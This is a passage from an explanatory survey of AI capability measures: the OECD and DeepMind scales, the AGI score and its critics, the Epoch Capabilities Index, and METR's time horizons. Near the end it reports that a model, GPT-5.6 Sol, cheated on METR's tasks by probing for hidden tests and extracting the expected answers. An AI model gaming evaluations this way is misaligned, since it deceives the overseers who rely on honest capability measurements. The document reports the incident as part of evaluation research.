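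A single total brings back the problem that separate scales avoid. If the measure adds up the gaps, a job that requires one more level on each of three scales gets the same total as a job that requires three more on one. That treats every step on every scale as equal, which the descriptions don't justify. Food preparation's high ranking may be an example. A kitchen job makes few demands on most scales, so its total can be small even if no robot can handle the food. The gaps for each scale would show this more clearly than the total. The exposure paper says that some occupations are most exposed to language systems and others to robotics, and does not treat exposure as a forecast of job losses.

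### One model on both ladders

DeepMind's ladder rates AI by comparing it with how well people perform, and merges abilities into one level. The OECD's scales mostly rate AI against fixed descriptions of ability, and keep abilities separate. The OECD offers level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. A program that can't pick up a cup couldn't meet that benchmark, but it could reach the top of DeepMind's ladder, which doesn't require physical abilities.

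The example of GPT-6 Astra illustrates the difference, but it is not a published rating. Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. If the games behind the two figures were equally hard, Astra learns new games better than a typical tester.

On DeepMind's ladder, that result might make Astra Competent at one kind of learning, although the testers may not count as skilled adults. Its overall level would depend on the other tasks. It would be a Competent general system if it matched the median skilled adult on most of a broad, agreed list of tasks. But if lasting learning were required, and Astra forgot each game once the session ended, it would stay at Emerging.

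On the OECD's scales, Astra would probably get at least a 3 for language, as the much older GPT-4o did. Its success at the games would be evidence for a higher rating in problem solving if it was as reliable on other kinds of problem. Level 4 for knowledge, learning and memory includes learning step by step through interaction with the world. Working out the rules of a game looks like part of this, but the experts would want to know whether Astra could still use those rules a week later. Astra would have no rating for handling objects unless someone connected it to a robot, but the missing rating would not lower its others.

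An employer could learn more from the OECD ratings about which jobs to try Astra on, but would still have to test it on the actual work. The OECD calls the indicators too broad for judging specific applications. DeepMind's ladder would be more useful for comparing Astra with the people already doing the work, provided the employer looked at the percentile for each task and not the overall level. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, now describe the levels as a first step and compare systems with people one ability at a time.

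## The AGI score and the Epoch index, two single numbers for general ability

DeepMind's ladder gives a system one level based on its results on "most" mental tasks but doesn't list those tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a list and a rule for adding up the results. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its AGI score runs from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

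The research organisation Epoch AI also publishes a single number for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch calculates it from many models' results on about 40 benchmarks, and no point on its scale represents a person's ability.

### Ten domains, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists built the theory by applying factor analysis, a statistical method based on the correlations between tests, to a century of test results. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also do well on others, but their scores on mental rotation tests follow a different pattern, psychologists infer two underlying abilities, or factors. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests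 now follow it.

The AGI score uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the hidden rule in a card-sorting game | 0 | 7 |
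| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
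| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many points depend on existing exams and benchmarks. In science, a system earns one point for top marks in the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry or biology, which American students take after demanding high-school courses, and a second for top marks in another of these subjects. Scoring more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, earns both arithmetic points, and 4 out of 6 on the GRE's essay questions earns all three writing points. Other tasks have only a description and examples.

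A grader also has to check that the system hasn't memorised the answers, for example by rewording the questions. The list is therefore not a fixed dataset, and anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. Two graders can reach different totals, a drawback that Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

Hendrycks and colleagues set the 100% mark using these thresholds, not the measured results of a sample of adults. The thresholds are high. They note that a top mark in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or above among those who took it. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and undergraduate probability. They say that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than having a college degree. Many graduates would fall short, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that it had 57% of a typical graduate's ability.

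The score also has a ceiling in each domain. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so even a much better model can't score higher in those domains. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The score excludes physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure a human-level mind, and they warn against using the total to predict which jobs AI will automate.

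### Three ways to combine the same ten scores

GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage makes the total hard to interpret. Its scores in the ten domains are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%, and their arithmetic mean is 57%.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores together instead:

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0% because one of its domain scores is 0%, which makes the product of all ten zero. Its minimum, the score in its weakest domain, is also 0%. The table shows what would happen if only the storage score changed.

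| Storage score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (actual) | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 1% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| 100% | 67% | 61% | 30% |

GPT-5 averages 63% in the other nine domains, so its score of zero for storing new memories lowers its arithmetic mean by only six points. Its geometric mean and minimum are both zero. The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. A system with 50% in every domain would rank below GPT-5 by the arithmetic mean but far above it by the other two.

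Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total can hide a serious weakness. They describe an imaginary system with an AGI score of 90% but zero for memory storage, which would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, a comparison that fits the lowest of the ten scores better than the average they chose.

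Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths make up for any weakness. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent p:

mean with exponent p = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls further, it approaches the minimum. Lower values of p therefore penalise uneven scores more. Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1 and calls this average a measure of coherence.

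| Exponent p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the whole range | 7% | 24% |

Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, a point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now give. More importantly, he gives the geometric mean as 16%, when it should be zero because any zero score makes a geometric mean zero. He avoids this by replacing each zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, the geometric mean would be 39% and the final figure about 36%, not 24%. The test results give no reason to prefer either floor, because graders award whole points and the smallest score above zero in any domain is 10%. The 24% therefore depends heavily on a number that Fourati chose for technical convenience.

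As a check on his result, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18%, depending on the version, on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and an easier set could have produced a score near 58%.

### Which weaknesses a strength can offset

Fourati's objection is strongest for memory. An assistant that can't retain anything new will struggle with a project that lasts for months, no matter how good it is at mathematics. But his rule treats every domain as equally indispensable. A deaf adult would get zero for auditory processing, so their geometric mean, and thus their general intelligence score, would also be zero. That is clearly wrong, so anyone defending a strict rule has to show that a particular ability is essential.

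The problem gets worse when Fourati applies the geometric mean inside each domain. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning drops from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if all five subtests count equally. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, and half marks for inferring general rules. The drop comes from a zero on the card-sorting task, which is worth one point in a hundred. Dividing an ability into more subtests makes a zero on at least one of them more likely.

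A model's strengths sometimes make up for its weaknesses. Developers get round the lack of long-term memory by putting whole documents or codebases into a model's context window, the text it can work with at one time. They also add web search to compensate for unreliable recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "contortions" because they are expensive and can hide the underlying weakness. Filling the context window works for a single session but not for a task that needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

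The right rule depends on the work. A chatbot that answers each customer's question separately may not need to remember earlier ones, so a zero for storage shouldn't count against it much. The same zero might be reason enough to reject a research assistant. Setting a minimum for each ability a job needs would handle both cases, but it would produce a separate result for each job instead of a single score.

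### Human categories and equal weights

Factor analysis of human test results describes how people differ. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the rest, and the ten domains mark where this tendency weakens. AI systems may not differ along the same lines. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but has no ability to store memories, which would be extraordinary in a person. In people, limited working memory holds back reasoning, but a language model may read a whole book at once and still fail to keep track of a few images.

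This matters less if the ten domains serve only as a checklist. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine has the abilities people have, so it is reasonable to test it against a list of human abilities, even if machines have a different structure. The list did reveal the missing memory, which a typical set of language benchmarks would not have tested. But a test that isolates one ability in people may not do so in a machine. For example, GPT-4 did badly at counting the letters in a word partly because language models process text in chunks of several letters, which has little to do with how well they read.

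The equal weights have a weaker basis. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each domain 10% to reward breadth, and they say other weights could be reasonable. They did not derive the weights from the domains' importance at work or from how well each predicts success at other tasks. Doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise GPT-5's total to 66%, while doubling the weight of the three memory domains would lower it to 50%.

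However, GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The claim that GPT-5 is more capable is therefore much better supported than the claim that it was 57% of the way to AGI.

### The case for one number

A single number loses less information when systems that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. This correlation is strong among language models.

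*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. With all the benchmarks put on a common scale, one factor accounted for 75% of the variation between models. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found the same percentage for eight kinds of task in Danish, and one factor accounted for nearly as much of the variation in Scandinavian and English collections.

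Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor behind 12 tests. A test's loading is the strength of its link to a factor, and it works like a correlation. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81, and mathematics had the highest at 0.96. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, and 0.81² is about 0.66, which matches the 65.6% they report for all the tests together.

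Yet one factor alone did not fit their data well. They needed a second, weaker factor for the tests of knowledge and of reading and writing, which had more in common with each other than general ability could explain. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an earlier paper led by Burnell, found three factors, labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The language modelling factor came mainly from tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Most later benchmark collections leave out such tests, which may be one reason they produce fewer factors.

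The usual comparison with human intelligence may be misleading even where one factor dominates. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac, among others, for the finding that many capabilities correlate highly with the computing power used in training. Larger models trained on more data tend to be better at almost everything. On Epoch AI's index, the ratings of the six listed sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder rise with every increase in size, from 87 to 119. A sample of such model families would show a strong general factor even if the factor reflected little more than size.

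*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* takes its 75% figure as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that popular benchmarks keep measuring the same thing. Both conclusions can be true. Tests that leave out memory, hearing and speed cannot show whether those abilities improve along with the rest.

If most benchmarks improve together, combining them gives a steadier measure of progress than any one of them, whatever the general factor turns out to be. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor accounted for about 94% of the variation in models' combined scores, compared with 66% of the variation in scores on a typical single test, because the peculiarities of individual tests largely cancel out.

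### How Epoch joins its benchmarks together

Benchmarks don't stay useful long enough to measure progress over many years. A test that separated the models of 2023 may be too easy for those of 2026, and few models have scores on both old and new tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out a method for linking benchmarks. Google DeepMind paid for the paper and some of its safety researchers worked on it, but Epoch AI's *Overview* of the Epoch index describes the index as independent. By June 2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks.

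Epoch assumes that each benchmark has its own success curve, with a difficulty and a slope (the *a* in the curve's formula). In place of ability, the formula uses a model's index score, which Epoch calls the model's capability.

An invented example shows how this links models that have taken different tests. An easy, a medium and a hard benchmark each have a slope of 0.1. An older model scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the medium one. A newer model scores 73% on the medium one and 27% on the hard one. Under the formula, the older model's 88% puts it 20 points above the easy benchmark, and its 50% puts it level with the medium one. The newer model's 73% puts it 10 points above the medium benchmark, and its 27% puts it 10 points below the hard one. The older model is therefore 10 points below the newer one and 20 points below the hard benchmark, so it would score about 12% on that benchmark,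 which it never took.

Real scores are noisy and the slopes are unknown, so Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the results. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) explains that this gives a better-founded estimate of uncertainty. A model now qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of a test carry little information about ability.

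The slope determines how quickly a benchmark goes from too hard to too easy as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same improvement in general ability can therefore look like a breakthrough on ARC-AGI and slow progress on WeirdML.

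### Why 150 means nothing by itself

The scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is for any success curve. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch fixes both by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5.

GPT-5's score of 150 is therefore set by convention and is unrelated to an IQ of 150. Differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. If the curves fit well, a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor whether it started at 100 or at 140.

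Equal gains on the index are not necessarily equal on other scales. Epoch AI observes that, when it launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. Linear growth on the index would then correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon.

The index also can't show whether a model is above or below human level. A group of people could in principle take the same benchmarks and get a score, but the score would mean little unless the benchmarks hardest for AI were also hardest for people.

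### What the index has shown

These are some of the leading models and their scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 table. The last column gives the 90% confidence interval for each score.

| Model | Released | Index | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
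| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

GPT-6 Astra, also released in September 2026, scored 167 in Epoch's first listing and 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October it was tied for first place with Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They put Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, while Lee puts Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch refits the whole scale as new results arrive, so a model's score can move by a point or two even if the model hasn't changed.

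The long-term trend is clearer than the ranking at the top. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, while models without extended reasoning improved by only 6. Epoch's calculation uses only benchmark scores and includes no assumption about how capability changes over time, so the steady rise is not built into the method. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, 14 points would take a typical model from 20% to above 80%, which helps explain why some benchmarks last only about a year.

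The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically holds it for about seven weeks. Some of those changes could be noise. Epoch counts GPT-5 Pro as a new leader because it scored 150.3 against GPT-5's 150, but GPT-5 Pro's range of 148.9 to 152.5 includes GPT-5's score. GPT-4 led for about a year, and the shorter leads since then probably do reflect a real increase in competition.

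The index inherits some faults from its benchmarks. Developers can train models to do well on particular tests, and Epoch thinks that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. The index may therefore overstate how close open-weight models are to the leading models. Developers may also publish only their best results, so Epoch runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards.

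### Good for trends, unreliable for a particular task

The tests in Ilić and Gignac's study had an average loading of 0.81 on the general factor. For a test with that loading, a prediction based on exact knowledge of a model's general ability would still have a typical error of √(1 − 0.81²), or about 0.59 standard deviations. Guessing that every model gets the average score has a typical error of 1 standard deviation, so knowing the general factor removes only about two fifths of the error. Errors of this kind cancel out in an index that averages over dozens of tests, but they remain for a buyer who wants a model for one task.

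General ability predicts a model's score on a particular test less well when the models being compared are similar in ability. Epoch's table runs from an early model at 54 to leading models above 160, and over so wide a range general ability explains much of the variation in test scores. If general ability varied only a quarter as much within a group of models, while the differences peculiar to each test stayed as large, its correlation with the test would fall from 0.81 to 0.33, and it would explain about 11% of the variation instead of 66%. So even though a researcher can find a dominant factor across every model since 2023, the overall ranking is little help to a company choosing between this month's best models.

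Lee gives Astra a higher general score than Fable 5.1, 166 to 164. But Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, using only benchmarks from those fields. Astra scores 170 in mathematics, a record, but its 164 in software engineering is below Fable 5.1's 167. On a hypothetical coding benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.21, the general scores predict 55% for Astra and 45% for Fable 5.1. The software engineering scores predict 45% for Astra and 60% for Fable 5.1.

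Even the scores for one field depend on which benchmarks go into them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, revised the tests in its own Intelligence Index twice in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how the gap between the same two models closed within a week. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 under the old version, and by 57 to 55 after Artificial Analysis removed a science test that had become too easy and added new ones. The two models then tied at 53 when the company added tests of workflow automation and of software work done by typing commands, both areas where Astra was stronger. So Astra led in one kind of software work and trailed in Epoch's broader measure of software engineering, and neither index was necessarily wrong.

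A test that every current model fails has no effect on these correlations, because the models all get the same score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If the other models do too, a factor analysis will find the same general factor with or without the test, and Epoch's method would give the test a very high difficulty and leave the ranking unchanged. A system could still need that ability to do someone's job.

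Progress on one task can also be much more sudden than progress on the index. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. At its recent rate, the index would rise by only about 7 points in that time. To find out whether AI could do its staff's work, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet replace its staff.

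## METR's time horizon, which measures tasks in human working time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, rates models in hours and minutes of human work, whereas a point on Epoch's index has no meaning outside the index. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR expects a model with a two-hour horizon to succeed in about half its attempts at two-hour tasks.

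*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR replaced them with a suite of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

### How METR gets the number

The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from about a second to 30 hours. These five were in the original suite.

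| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data from one format to another | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

A program scores every answer. For tasks with continuous scores, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance, so each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

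To find out how long the tasks take, METR mostly paid outside professionals to do them. They had about five years' experience on average and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For seven machine learning research problems, everyone got eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score that people reached in about that time. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no usable human times, including 21 of the original tasks.

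Each model then attempts each task about eight times, through a harness that lets it run commands and code. METR fits a success curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

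METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it, not on models' scores as Epoch does, so testing a new model doesn't change any other model's time horizon.

### What a two-hour horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon describe how hard a task is for a person. Many people mistake them for the time a model can work without help. A model is typically several times faster than people at the tasks it completes, so it might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. It might also work for ten hours and fail at a task that takes a person one hour.

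METR doesn't count a series of short tasks as one long task. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

A model can have a 50% success rate at a given task length because it always completes some tasks and always fails others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the older suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's attempts at a task all ended the same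 way in 83% of cases, while METR's curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. A model that fails a task will therefore often fail it again on another attempt. Some property of the tasks other than their length must determine many of the results.

### Horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos

The table shows the 50% horizons, in minutes, that METR published in January 2026. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval on the newer suite.

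| Model | Older suite | Newer suite | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

In March 2026 METR found a mistake in these figures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow and lengthened the strongest models' horizons. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's corrected horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes.

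In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon plot. It estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that METR's rule for fitting the trend excludes models with horizons above 16 hours. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described the plot as ending with Mythos. METR tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not endorse any of the results.

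The original study found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The newer task suite gives the same long-run figure but faster growth since 2023, with a doubling every 131 days rather than the 165 found with the older suite. Most of this difference comes from the change of tasks. For example, GPT-5's horizon is 26 times GPT-4's on the older suite and 61 times on the newer one.

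### From half the time to 99% of the time

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which it expects a model to succeed 80% of the time, because few employers would hand over work to a system that fails at half of it. On the older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

These two points determine the whole curve. Under METR's formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (h/t)^β. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so:

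4 = (289 / 27)^β

β = ln 4 / ln(289 / 27) ≈ 0.585

Each doubling of a task's length therefore divides the odds by 2^0.585, or 1.5. The average for models in METR's original study was about 1.8, so Opus 4.5's curve is unusually shallow. At 99% the odds are 99 to 1, which gives:

99 = (289 / t)^0.585

t = 289 / 99^(1/0.585) ≈ 0.11 minutes, or about 7 seconds

The seven-second figure for Opus 4.5 comes from extending a curve far beyond the data used to fit it, not from measurement, so it does not show that the model was reliable only for seven seconds of work. Another reasonable curve gives a very different answer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord considers whether success decays as radioactive atoms do, with the same risk of failure in each minute of the task. The formula for the chance of success would then be P = 2^(−t/h).

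| Success rate | METR's curve | Constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

The two curves agree at 50% because both start from that figure, but they differ by a factor of nearly 40 at 99%. In a reply to critics written for METR, Kwa (2026) says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length. The suite has 228 tasks in total. The measurement would also require that almost none of the tasks be faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

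The shallow curve can also inflate the 50% horizon. Models occasionally fail at very easy tasks, and METR's formula can fit those failures only by flattening the curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. With these better results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. METR found that this defect in the formula mattered much only for the model closest to the limit of the task suite.

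Kwa accepts that a more flexible curve would be better for high success rates, but he defends the simple one as easy to understand and says there are too few tasks to support many more parameters. He also warns against assuming that people can delegate any task shorter than the 50% horizon. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, especially if mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Even when a longer horizon halves how often a person must step in, each remaining failure may be harder to fix.

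### Where the tasks run out

The suite has few tasks long enough to test the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR measured human times for five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Across the whole suite, 29% of the times are estimates, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

Times from human attempts and estimated times are both rough. METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task with a true length of four hours could easily have an estimate of one hour or sixteen. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose recorded times are too long, which would make the best models' horizons too long as well. Allowing for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR calls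 the calculation very uncertain. A bias in the other direction comes from METR ignoring failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. People failed at more than half their attempts at many of the long tasks, and the recorded times would probably be longer if they had kept going until they succeeded.

METR's suite has so few long tasks that a handful of them can change the result. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from public research problems on which the model did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar problems elsewhere. But the blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that training could easily affect the measure, even by accident. The first suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long,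 the range that mattered for the leading models of 2025, and their topics were public. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the original paper replied that the team had made roughly the minimum number of tasks needed for acceptable margins of error.

Cheating caused a larger problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

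| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule measures how often the model did the work as instructed. It may understate what the model could have done, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer as equal to doing the work. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends beyond five working years. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement and relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead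 of its rivals.

### Why METR trusts the trend more than any one horizon

Kwa writes that he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5. On the older task suite, the model's confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Another blog post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly better.

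Overlapping intervals are less of a problem than they seem, because the errors are correlated across models. If METR happened to pick easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long, but the order of the models would hardly change. Kwa therefore expects comparisons between models to be somewhat more precise than the horizons themselves. He still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

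The growth rate is even more secure, because horizons have risen from about two seconds for GPT-2, in 2019, to many hours. Kwa and colleagues calculated how errors would affect a forecast that starts from o1, which had a 39-minute horizon. On the trend at the time, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. It would get there only about seven months later if every horizon were really half as long, but another 4.8 years later if the doubling time were really twice as long.

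So the forecast depends heavily on the doubling time, and changing the task suite altered the recent doubling time by a fifth. Kwa also reports a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because it has so few measured times for long tasks. There is strong evidence of rapid exponential growth on these tasks, but much weaker evidence for any particular recent rate. It is even less clear what a horizon of months would mean, because METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas a project lasting months usually involves other people. Kwa says there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean working for three years with a manager's feedback or without it.

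### Whose working time

A time horizon has a comparison group, just as a percentile does. The people METR timed were skilled but had never worked on the software involved in each task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor.

To test how much familiarity with the code matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real repairs from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One job, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. Models failed at it in all 30 attempts, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 93-minute one. Across these repairs, the contractors' times predicted the models' results much better than the maintainers' times did. A model with an eight-hour horizon is therefore comparable to an outsider working for eight hours, while an experienced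 employee might do the same job in one or two.

If METR applied its method to the successes and failures of the people it timed, their 50% horizon would be only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours a task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is too low, because the payment scheme encouraged contractors to give up early on hard tasks and move on to others. They advise against comparing it directly with a model's horizon. Still, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model is as good as a person given two hours, since many people given that long would fail.

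### Is human time a good measure of difficulty for a machine?

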